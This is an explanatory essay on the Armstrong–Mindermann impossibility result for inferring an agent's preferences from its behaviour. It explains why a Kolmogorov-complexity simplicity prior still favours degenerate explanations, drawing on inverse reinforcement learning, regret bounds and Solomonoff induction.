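# Kolmogorov complexity as a simplicity prior for inferring preferences, and why it does not single out one explanation of behaviour

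## What can behaviour alone say about what an agent wants?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A simplicity prior based on this measure is a formal version of Occam's razor that gives more weight, before any evidence comes in, to hypotheses with shorter programs. It is a natural tool for inferring preferences, because one piece of behaviour usually has many possible explanations. A person who skips lunch may not be hungry, or may be hungry and bad at planning. An observer has to separate what the person wants from how well the person pursues it, and a rule that favours the shorter explanation might make this possible.

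Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, writes in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that he at first thought Kolmogorov complexity might help in this way. He and his colleague Sören Mindermann came to the opposite view in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018). They argue first that behaviour alone puts no limit on what an agent might want, and then that a preference for simplicity does not provide one. The first claim does not depend on program length, and a very small agent is enough to introduce it.

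### An agent with two buttons and a switch

Armstrong describes a world with three buttons. The agent can press two of them, here called left and right, and only an outside observer can press the third, X. The agent's full algorithm is to start by pressing left, switch to the other button each time the observer presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

Armstrong offers three reward functions, that is, three ways of scoring what happens, that could each stand for what this agent wants.

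| The agent's reward | How well it pursues the reward | What the observer does by pressing X |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times it presses left | Well, until X interferes | Overrides the agent's wishes, like coercive brain surgery |
| Number of times it presses right | Badly, until X helps | Frees the agent from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation |
| Left presses while the count of X is even, right presses while it is odd | Perfectly, at all times | Changes which button gives the agent pleasure |

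The three stories have very different implications for what a well-meaning outsider should do. Pressing X harms the agent in the first story but rescues it in the second. Yet all three are consistent with the same algorithm and the same sequence of presses.

One reader of Armstrong's post asked why these three rewards are more natural than a constant reward, or one that counts all button presses. Their only advantage is that they are easy to tell as stories. Another reader objected that biology would decide the matter, because if the agent's evolutionary fitness falls whenever the count of X is odd, then X damages the agent and the first story is right. That may be a sensible way to judge a living creature, but it relies on an outside standard of damage that the record of presses does not contain.

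### Rewards, policies and planners

Inverse reinforcement learning deals with such questions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a high total reward. This suits chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but a reward function for scrambling an egg is much harder to write down. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

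The method has practical uses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it alongside the dynamic discrete choice model, an older related method from economics. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists used the dynamic discrete choice model to estimate what Danish car buyers want and then to compute the effects of car taxes that Denmark has never had, which they could not have done by copying past behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give further reasons to infer the reward instead of copying behaviour: a machine that has learned the goal can outperform the person it learned from, and it can pursue that goal in a new setting.

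Rawat and Rust note that both fields infer preferences by assuming that people are rational, meaning that their choices over time maximise an expected reward. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can still infer about preferences without that assumption.

A **state** is a description of the situation the agent is in. For the button agent, this description can simply be whether the count of X is even or odd. An **action** is something the agent can do in a state, here pressing left or right. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each next state after each action. States, actions, transition probabilities and a starting state together make up the environment, which mathematicians call a Markov decision process without a reward function.

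A **policy**, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. The button agent's policy is "left when even, right when odd". To simplify the analysis, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only policies without chance or memory, so the agent does the same thing whenever it returns to the same state. This excludes agents that learn as they go, but the paper states that its results hold without the restriction.

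A **reward function**, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each state and action. This range is symmetric, so if R is a candidate, its negative, −R, is too.

The **planner**, p, maps each reward function to the policy the agent would follow if it had that reward. It includes all the agent's rationality, irrationality and biases. A planner p and a reward function R form a **decomposition** of the policy π, or a compatible pair, when p(R) = π.

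The three stories about the button agent are three decompositions. In the first, the planner picks the higher-scoring action while the count of X is even and the lower-scoring one while it is odd. With a preference for left, this produces left and then right, as observed. The second planner swaps even and odd, so a preference for right produces the same two presses. The third planner picks the higher-scoring action in every state.

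Planners in the research literature look less contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann take theirs from work by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which simulated agents walk through a grid of streets with vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle bars. One type of agent is simply noisy. Two other types are inconsistent over time, so that a nearby doughnut shop diverts them from a long-term plan, but only one of these foresees its own weakness. Each type also has a version that is unsure which restaurants are open, which makes six planners in all. The same walk can indicate different preferences depending on which planner produced it.

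Armstrong and Mindermann then assume, in the observer's favour, that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state, including states it has never reached. Armstrong allows the observer to learn the policy by any means, even by studying the wiring of the agent's brain. Once the policy is known, he writes, "there is nothing more that observing h can teach us", where h is the human under study. A real observer has a limited and noisy sample, so it cannot learn anything from behaviour that this ideal observer cannot. However, two brains that produced the same actions by different internal steps would count as the same policy, so the formal problem leaves out any hint in those steps about what the agent wants.

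### Any reward function fits any policy

With these definitions the basic result takes two lines.

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. It uses a planner that ignores its input, so an agent built this way would act the same no matter what it wanted. Since such a planner exists for every policy, an observer who knows π completely but nothing else cannot rule out any reward function. The button agent, for example, may love left, love right, be indifferent, or hate every press it makes.

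Behaviour rules out any planner that cannot produce π, whatever its reward. Every other planner fits π when paired with at least one reward function. Behaviour therefore restricts which planner and reward can go together, but not the reward on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a finding of this form in the restaurant study, that either the agent's choices are very noisy or the agent is of the type that fails to foresee its own lapses. An agent with strong tastes and a lot of noise behaves much like one with weak tastes and little noise, so the data support only an either-or conclusion.

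Probabilities do not by themselves help an observer identify the agent's reward function. Suppose the observer has a finite list of reward functions and considers all planners equally likely, where a planner is any way of assigning a policy to each reward function on the list. For any reward function R, the share of planners that turn R into the observed policy is one divided by the number of policies. The button agent has two states and two actions, so there are four possible policies and the share is a quarter, whether the agent loves or hates left. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the same factor, so the posterior equals the prior.

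There is good reason to reject a planner that ignores its input, since it is implausible and arguably not a planner at all, but rejecting it requires an assumption about which planners are believable, and the policy does not contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point in moral philosophy that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. Here the "is" is the policy, the "ought" is the reward, and the further premise is a claim about how the agent's wants shape its actions.

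### How much a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann's second theorem gives some reason to doubt that a machine can avoid this problem in practice by acting cautiously on the agent's behalf, with a policy that does fairly well under most of the candidate rewards. The theorem concerns a machine that has watched the human in one environment and must choose its own policy in another, which has the same states and actions but possibly different transition probabilities.

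Write V(π, R) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect from the starting state when R is the reward function, and V\*(R) for the most that any policy could collect. The **regret** of π under R is the shortfall:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R).

The worst-case regret of π is its largest regret over all reward functions in the range. According to the theorem, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the highest regret that any policy can reach.

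The published proof splits into two cases, but a single identity carries it. If every reward changes sign, then so does the total, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). Adding the regret of π under R to its regret under −R gives

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R) + V\*(−R) + V(π, R) = V\*(R) + V\*(−R).

The policy cancels out, so the machine's two regrets add up to the same total whatever it does. At least one of them must therefore be at least half that total.

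The policy that does worst under R does best under −R, so V\*(−R) is minus the lowest value that any policy gets under R. The sum V\*(R) + V\*(−R) is therefore the difference in value between the best and worst policies under R, which is the largest regret any policy can have under R. Some reward function R makes this difference as large as possible, because the difference varies continuously with R and the set of reward functions is closed and bounded. For that R, the sum equals the maximum regret over all reward functions and policies, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half that maximum.

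The smallest example is a single choice between two actions, a and b, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Always picking a has a worst-case regret of 2, which occurs when a is worth −1 and b is worth 1, and always picking b has the same worst case. Flipping a fair coin falls short of the better action, on average, by half the difference between the rewards, which is at most 1. No other probability has a lower worst case. If one action is worth 1 and the other −1, a machine that picks a with probability q has an expected regret of 2(1 − q) when a is the better action and 2q when b is. These add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when q is 1/2.

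In this example, a machine can reach the bound only if it does not settle on one action; otherwise it faces the full 2. Considering only compatible rewards does not change the bound, because Theorem 1 shows that every reward function is compatible with the observed policy.

The result has two limits. First, it concerns the worst case, so a machine's expected loss is small if there are good grounds for considering R far more likely than −R, though the policy cannot provide those grounds. Second, the proof relies on −R throughout, so the argument would no longer hold if an observer could rule out the negatives of plausible reward functions for some independent reason.

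Similar results predate the application to preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved one for a machine that observes its rewards through a faulty sensor. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. If every kind of sensor fault is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible. The proof, in the long version of the paper, also compares the best outcome in one environment with the worst outcome in its mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly describe the human's policy as a corrupted version of the policy that would be best for the human, which the machine has to infer from the corrupted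 one.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss inverse reinforcement learning as a partial remedy for faulty sensors, since a machine can learn about states other than its current one from a supervisor's actions. This assumes that the supervisor knows the true reward and acts on it in a way the machine can interpret. An observer who knows nothing about the supervisor's planner can't interpret the actions this way, so they don't help it correct for a faulty sensor.

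A later theorem shows that the half depends little on the details. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures loss as a proportion of the attainable value and gives the case of two states where the true reward may lie in either one. The best a policy can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value whichever reward is true.

### Rescaling, too few environments, and unknown rationality

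Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have known from the start that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. But most of their writing on this problem is about two milder ambiguities, for which they have good answers.

The mildest ambiguity is in the units of reward. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. Observation can't remove it, but it doesn't need to be removed, because a machine that maximises the doubled reward behaves exactly like one that maximises the original.

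Amin and Singh's other category, experimental unidentifiability, arises when the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. A woman who walks through a café on the way to her desk each morning may want coffee, or the café may be on the only route to her desk. An observer could find out which by opening a second route. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can place the agent in any environment needs only a small number of them to pin down a reward on d states within an error of ε. That number grows in proportion to the logarithm of d/ε. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), two grid worlds share the same reward features and differ only in layout, yet even unlimited feedback in one may not rule out rewards that fail in the other.

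Recent work precisely describes the ambiguity within a single environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out the standard case, in which the agent follows the softmax rule. In state s, it takes action a with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), so better actions are more likely but none is certain. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward r(s, a) plus β times the expected value V(s′) of the next state s′, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions.

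Now choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

where E stands for the expectation over the next state. This is potential shaping. It works like a deposit, paid out in one state and reclaimed, with discounting, in the next. Under the new reward the value of every state s rises by Φ(s). In the formula for Q, the term β E[Φ(s′)] that enters through the next state's value cancels the one that the shaping subtracted, and Q(s, a) also rises by Φ(s). Because this is the same amount for every action available in s, the probabilities do not move, and the shaped agent behaves exactly like the unshaped one.

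Conversely, if two reward functions lead a softmax agent to the same behaviour in a given environment, they differ only by a shaping term of this form. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in economics and to Cao and colleagues (2021) in machine learning. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a closed formula for all the reward functions that produce a given softmax policy, exactly one for each value function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identification results from finite to general state and action spaces.

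Economists often remove the remaining ambiguity in the rewards by setting the reward of one known action in each state to zero. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. Kang shows that the ratio of two actions' probabilities gives the difference between their Q values, and that the known zero then gives an equation for the value of each state. The observer can use these values to compute every other reward exactly.

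Behaviour determines a unique reward function here, although it could not exclude any in Theorem 1, because the planner is now known. Kang's first step recovers Q values from probabilities, which requires knowing that the agent turns Q values into probabilities by the softmax rule. All these results describe the rewards that satisfy p(R) = π for one planner p, fixed in advance. Theorem 1 lets p vary, and every reward function satisfies the equation for some p.

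van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, are explicit about what they hold fixed. They treat the discount factor as known, because finding it from choices requires further assumptions or other sources of information. They also set the temperature, which governs how random the choices are, to 1, because behaviour cannot separate it from the scale of the reward. Both quantities belong to the planner: one is the agent's patience and the other its reliability. Even inside a model that fixes the form of the planner, then, observers have to settle parts of it by hand. The same paper notes that one reward function behind any softmax policy is the logarithm of the policy itself. An agent with that reward likes each action exactly as much as it tends to take it, which is a correct account of its wants within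 the model and an entirely uninformative one.

Suppose the assumption about the planner is wrong, and the agent acts on its reward R as a softmax agent would act on −R. Kang's procedure, applied to this agent's behaviour, recovers −R and fits the data perfectly. Fixing one action's reward at zero does not expose the error, because the negative of zero is still zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann add this third ambiguity, over how rational the agent is, to Amin and Singh's two. The usual way to resolve doubts about a reward is to observe the agent in more environments, and much current work relies on this. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for instance, the learner creates varied environments for the agent it studies, and again assumes that the agent is a softmax chooser. Varied environments help because the shaping term depends on the transition probabilities. A term that cancels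 out in one layout will in general not cancel in another, so the agent's behaviour in the second layout shows that the reward is false.

If the planner is unknown, observing the agent in new layouts cannot settle what it wants. An agent that always does what is best under R behaves identically, in every possible environment, to one that always does what is worst under −R. This is because a policy that maximises total reward under R also minimises it under −R, whatever the states, actions and transition probabilities. Each planner is one short rule that applies everywhere, not a list of memorised actions, so the objection to planners that ignore their input does not apply to either.

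Theorem 1 also holds across many environments. If the description of each state includes the name of its environment, the agent's behaviour in all of them becomes a single policy in one large environment, and the two-line proof applies unchanged. An observer who limits the possible planners beforehand, for example to the six restaurant-goers, may still learn a good deal from watching them in new streets. Without such a limit, observing the agent in more environments only adds to the observer's knowledge of the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann already assumed to be complete.

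## How is Kolmogorov complexity meant to choose among the explanations?

Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function, so an observer needs another reason to prefer one decomposition over the others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives an everyday example of a watch that shows one o'clock. The watch may be right, but it may also be two hours slow at three o'clock, or a friend may have put it forward as a joke at ten in the morning. All three explanations fit the reading, yet most people trust the watch. The reading depends on the true time and the watch's error, much as a policy depends on a reward function and the planner applied to it. If simplicity justifies trusting the watch, it might also indicate what an agent wants.

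### Measuring simplicity

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each, one all 9s and the other random. A one-line program can produce the first by printing 9 a thousand times. The second has no pattern for a program to use, so its shortest program has to contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it does not specify which number.

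**Kolmogorov complexity**, written K(x) for an object x, is therefore much lower for the first number than for the second. Most objects, like the random number, have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are few short programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs of n − 11 bits or fewer, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string.

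Kolmogorov complexity also applies to functions, since a program can compute a function's output from its input. K(p, R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner p and the reward function R.

Kolmogorov complexity, K, applies only to computable planners and reward functions, meaning those that some program produces. Armstrong and Mindermann let each reward be any real number between −1 and 1, and there are more real numbers than programs, so most reward functions have no program. Excluding these matters little when there are finitely many states, because rounding each reward to ten decimal places hardly changes how good any policy is and leaves only finitely many reward functions. A planner is then a finite table that lists a policy for each reward function, and every finite table has a program.

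### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the programming language. The **invariance theorem** limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

This can be proved by putting an interpreter for language A, written in language B, in front of the shortest program for x in A. The result is a program for x in B, so K_B(x) is at most K_A(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

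The constant c does not depend on x. If c is 10,000 bits, a string with a complexity of a million bits in one language has a complexity of at least 990,000 bits in the other. If the complexities of two objects differ by more than 2c in one language, the same object is simpler in both languages.

However, Armstrong and Mindermann note that c can be arbitrarily large, and the theorem does not settle which of two objects is simpler when their complexities are close. Anyone can build a language in which a chosen object has a one-bit program by writing the object into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a language that encodes the intended decomposition as "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long encoding. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming a "natural" language, though they admit that this term has no rigorous definition. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly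 assume a "reasonable" language.

### An ideal reasoner

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds N bits. Writing N into the program takes only about log₂ N bits, so for a large enough N the whole program is shorter than N bits. It would then print a string that, by the definition of K, no program that short can print.

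Finding a short program for an object shows that its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is low, but in general no search can confirm that K is high, because there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. File compressors therefore give only upper bounds on K. Rathmanner and Hutter still regard K as a gold standard and compare it to perfect play in chess, which no player can calculate but which programmers can try to approximate.

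Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore concerns an ideal reasoner that knows the agent's whole policy and the complexity of every decomposition. If even this reasoner cannot use simplicity to identify what the agent wants, the failure cannot be due to a lack of computing power.

### From bits to odds

The **simplicity prior** gives each decomposition a probability in proportion to

2^(−K(p, R)).

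This is also the chance of producing its shortest program by flipping a coin for each bit. To keep these chances from adding up to more than 1, the prior uses a version of K in which every program marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another.

Each extra bit halves the probability. If one decomposition is shorter than another, the prior favours it by the following odds.

| Difference in length | Odds in favour of the shorter decomposition |
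|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| 20 bits | about a million to 1 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 to 1 |

The odds between two decompositions depend only on the difference in their lengths. If both take about a billion bits but one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one is still favoured by 1,024 to 1. The choice of language can therefore matter a lot. If the constant c is 100 bits, roughly a dozen typed characters, changing the language can shift the difference in length by up to 200 bits and the odds by a factor of up to 2^200.

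### The usual answer to No Free Lunch

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result about compatible rewards a No Free Lunch theorem, after a family of results from the 1990s about learning and search. The best-known one for learning, by David Wolpert, concerns a program that sees the labels of some examples, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the rest. For each labelling that fits the known labels and gives a new example a 1, another fits just as well and gives it a 0. So if all labellings are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time on average. Similarly, the observer who considered all planners equally likely ended up with the probabilities it started with.

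The theorem treats all labellings as equally likely. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that this assumption is far from neutral, because almost all labellings are incompressible and the average is therefore mostly over problems with nothing to learn. To show that real problems differ, they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and data tables. In most cases the labels, together with the network needed to decode them, took up much less space than a plain list of the labels. They also turned tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, which generalised to new cases even though the tables have no spatial structure. They attribute this to a general bias towards simple patterns, found in both the networks and the data.

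The strongest guarantee for a simplicity prior comes from sequence prediction. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of program length around 1960, proposed a predictor that averages the forecasts of all computable hypotheses, weighting each by 2 to the power of minus its complexity. Suppose that a program of k bits generates the sequence. At each step the predictor gives some probability to the wrong next symbol. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the standard bound: over the whole infinite sequence, these error probabilities add up to at most

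k ln 2 + a constant.

For a program of 100 bits, this is about 69 plus the constant.

The proof starts with the true hypothesis, which has a weight of 2^(−k) and gives the actual sequence a probability of 1. The weighted average therefore gives every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−k). That probability is the product of the probabilities p₁, p₂, … that the predictor gave to each correct symbol. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of −ln pₜ is at most k ln 2. Each error probability 1 − pₜ is no larger than −ln pₜ, so the sum of the error probabilities is also at most k ln 2. The constant allows for differences between versions of the predictor.

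A similar result covers sequences that involve chance. If a program of k bits computes the true probabilities of a sequence of 0s and 1s, the squared differences between those probabilities and the predictor's sum to at most about 0.35k plus a constant, on average. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Marcus Hutter regards this kind of bound as the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

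Bauwens and Kuznetsov extend these guarantees to a case that closely resembles learning a policy. Their example is a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple but the films are not, so a bound that depends on the complexity of films and labels together is of little use. They prove that if a k-bit program computes the correct labels within a fixed time limit, the squared error probabilities on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴, whatever the films are. The unsquared error probabilities can add up without limit, though their sum grows very slowly in the worst cases Bauwens and Kuznetsov have found. An agent that chooses between two actions is also labelling each situation it meets, so a simplicity prior can learn a simple policy of this kind even if the agent's surroundings are very complicated.

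### A smaller gain in optimisation

The remedy is weaker for optimisation, the search for the input that gives an unknown function its highest value, such as the drug mixture most likely to cure a patient. An optimisation algorithm tests one input at a time. If all functions are equally likely, an algorithm that moves towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that moves towards lower values.

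Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replace this assumption with a simplicity prior over functions. They prove that once the search space is large enough, some algorithms do better than others, even when success is measured by the number of tests needed to find the maximum.

The proof uses an earlier result that algorithms tie only if rearranging a function's values never changes its probability. Consider functions on a million points that equal 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length describes the function, however large the space. If the 1 is at a position with no pattern, the program needs about 19 bits or more. The prior gives these two functions different probabilities, which breaks the tie.

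The same functions also limit the gain, because a simple function can be as hard to search as a complicated one. Tests of such a function return 0 until one hits the right point, so if all positions are equally likely, the search takes about 500,000 tests on average. The prior gives these functions substantial weight because each can be described in about 20 bits plus a constant, against roughly a million bits for a random function with values 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues show that, as a result, the expected number of tests grows in proportion to the size of the space for every algorithm. They add that the constant of proportion may be tiny, so good and bad algorithms can still differ greatly under this prior.

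Armstrong and Mindermann describe a simplicity prior as the general way around No Free Lunch results, and Armstrong first expected it to work for preferences too. This was plausible because a few wants and habitual mistakes might explain a wide range of behaviour, as a few physical laws explain many observations. The decomposition of behaviour into wants and mistakes that people would accept might then also be the shortest.

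### Why observation cannot correct the prior

In sequence prediction, the evidence can make up for a poor prior. Suppose an awkward choice of language makes the hypothesis "always 1" 100 bits longer than "a fair coin decides", and the sequence is all 1s. The coin hypothesis gives each new 1 a probability of one half, so every observation doubles the odds in favour of "always 1". After 100 observations the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after 110 the odds favour the true one by 1,024 to 1. Solomonoff's predictor can therefore work despite an arbitrary constant in its measure of complexity, because a bad choice of language only delays learning.

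For two decompositions (p₁, R₁) and (p₂, R₂), Bayes' rule gives the odds after the observer has seen some actions D:

P(p₁, R₁ | D) / P(p₂, R₂ | D) = [P(D | p₁, R₁) / P(D | p₂, R₂)] × 2^(K(p₂, R₂) − K(p₁, R₁)).

The factor in square brackets compares how well the two decompositions predicted the actions. If both produce the same policy, they made the same predictions in every state, so the factor equals 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. Observation still eliminates decompositions that produce a different policy, but it doesn't change the relative odds of those that produce the right one. If the first story about the button agent, in which it loves pressing left, is ten bits shorter than the second, in which it loves pressing right, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first, however many presses we observe.

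Further observation can show which explanation of the watch is right, but it can't do the same for compatible decompositions. If it is really three o'clock, the sun will set two hours earlier by the watch than if the watch is right, so anyone who waits until evening can find out. Two planners that produce the same policy also give different predictions about what the agent would do if it wanted something else, but an observer sees the agent only with the reward function it has. If the agent's wants appear to change over time, as the button agent's do whenever someone presses X, those changes are already part of the policy, and every compatible decomposition accounts for them.

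Solomonoff's guarantee therefore applies to the policy, not to the reward function behind it. Rathmanner and Hutter do not see this as a defect, because from a purely practical point of view only predictions matter, not the models that produce them. An observer who only wants to predict which button the agent will press next can ignore the three stories. But a machine that has to decide whether to press X on the agent's behalf must choose among them, because the right decision depends on which story is true. If the machine relies only on behaviour and the simplicity prior, its decision depends on which story has the shorter program.

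## Why are empty explanations nearly as short as any can be?

Anyone who knows only an agent's policy can write down three explanations of it: the agent wants nothing, it wants to do exactly what it does, or it wants to do anything but that. Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations **degenerate decompositions**. They contain no information about the agent beyond its behaviour, yet a simplicity prior ranks them close to the top because no explanation of the same policy can be much shorter.

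### Three explanations that fit every agent

The agent that wants nothing has the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which returns π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the **indifferent planner**, p_π. They pair it with the reward function 0, which gives every action in every state a reward of zero. The planner ignores this input as it would any other, so

p_π(0) = π,

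and the pair is compatible with the policy. On this account the agent acts from habit alone.

The agent that wants to do exactly what it does needs a reward function made from its policy:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise.

The **greedy planner**, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Under R_π, only π(s) earns a reward of 1 in each state s. The greedy planner therefore picks π(s) in every state, so p_g(R_π) = π.

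The explanation that pressing X changes the button agent's tastes is a decomposition of this kind. Its reward function only restates the policy as a list of rewards, though the explanation sounds like a claim about the agent's psychology.

A fully rational planner, which looks ahead, produces the same policy from R_π as the greedy planner, because 1 is the maximum reward at any step and following π gets it at every step. The argument therefore does not depend on the greedy planner, which may seem a poor model of a person, since people often give something up now for a benefit later. Armstrong uses the fully rational planner in his version of the argument. He also lets the reward depend on everything that has happened so far, so his construction covers agents with memory. The greedy planner needs less code because it does not use the transition probabilities.

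For the agent that wants to do anything else, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by

−p(R) = p(−R).

A negated planner treats every reward as its opposite, so the **anti-greedy planner**, −p_g, picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is −R_π, which charges the agent 1 for whatever it does and nothing for what it leaves undone. The two minus signs cancel:

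−p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

The button agent now hates every press it makes and always chooses the press it hates.

Regret, the shortfall from the best possible total reward, shows how little these accounts contain. Under the zero reward and under R_π, the agent's regret is zero because no policy could get more reward. Under −R_π, the agent gets −1 at every step, when any other action would have given it 0. The agent in a degenerate decomposition therefore makes no mistakes or makes one at every step, whereas a believable account of a person would include particular mistakes that are worse in some situations than in others.

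### What a machine would do with each reward

Suppose a machine uses one of these reward functions to represent what a person wants, and tries to maximise it. If the reward is zero everywhere, helping the person scores the same as harming them, as does every other outcome. The machine's behaviour would then depend on arbitrary details of its design, such as how it breaks ties.

A machine that maximises R_π in the person's place copies every decision the person would have made. If the person always forgets an umbrella, so does the machine. Copying is enough for some purposes. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, observed that researchers usually apply inverse reinforcement learning to mimic an agent that already performs well. But a perfect copy cannot do better than the original, and doing better was one reason for inferring a reward.

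R_π is even less useful to a machine that assists from outside. Under R_π, the person already earns the highest possible reward in every state, so the machine cannot increase that reward by steering them to a different state. The button agent, for example, earns 1 on every turn whether or not anyone presses X.

A machine that maximizes −R_π in the person's place does anything except what the person would have done. Where the person brakes at a red light, braking scores −1, while accelerating and swerving both score 0. A machine that assists the button agent from outside cannot raise the agent's reward on any turn, because the agent loses 1 whichever button it presses. It can only reduce the number of turns, so if a switched-off agent scores 0, the machine does best by switching the agent off at once.

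### Why no explanation can be much shorter

An account of a few wants and habitual mistakes may be much shorter than a list of the behaviour it explains. Two inequalities show why, even then, the degenerate decompositions are nearly as short as that account.

The first inequality puts a floor under the length of every explanation. A program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, and it becomes a program for the policy. If that instruction takes c₁ bits, then for every compatible pair

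K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁.

No decomposition can be more than c₁ bits shorter than the policy's shortest program. If one were, adding the instruction to it would give an even shorter program for the policy, which is impossible by the definition of K.

The second inequality sets an upper limit on the length of the degenerate decompositions. A short piece of code, the same for every agent, builds each of them from a program for the policy. The table gives this code in Python, where `lambda` introduces a function, `pi` is the program that computes the policy, and `A` is the list of actions.

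| Decomposition | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | `lambda R: pi` | `lambda s, a: 0` |
| Greedy | `lambda R: lambda s: max(A, key=lambda a: R(s, a))` | `lambda s, a: int(pi(s) == a)` |
| Anti-greedy | `lambda R: lambda s: min(A, key=lambda a: R(s, a))` | `lambda s, a: -int(pi(s) == a)` |

The longest of the three takes 78 characters, or 624 bits at eight bits each. Write c₂ for the number of bits that the longest wrapper needs in whatever language the prior uses. Each degenerate decomposition then has a complexity of at most K(π) + c₂, and combining this with the first inequality gives

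K(degenerate) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂.

This holds for every compatible pair (p, R), including the shortest, so all three degenerate decompositions are at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than the shortest pair.

Suppose a list of everything a person would do in every state takes a trillion bits, and a good account of the person's wants and mistakes generates the same behaviour from only a million. A simplicity prior should favour this saving. But adding the instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns the account into a program for the policy, so K(π) is at most a million bits plus c₁. The indifferent decomposition then takes at most a million bits plus c₁ + c₂.

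The `pi` inside the indifferent planner could be this same account. It would compute the person's wants, then their mistakes, and finally the action, and the planner would return only the action. The degenerate decomposition therefore gets the full benefit of the compression, even though its official reward function is zero.

Armstrong describes the result as complexity shifting between the planner and the reward. The indifferent decomposition puts all the information about the policy in its planner, while the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions put it all in their reward functions. The total complexity hardly changes, and the prior depends only on that total.

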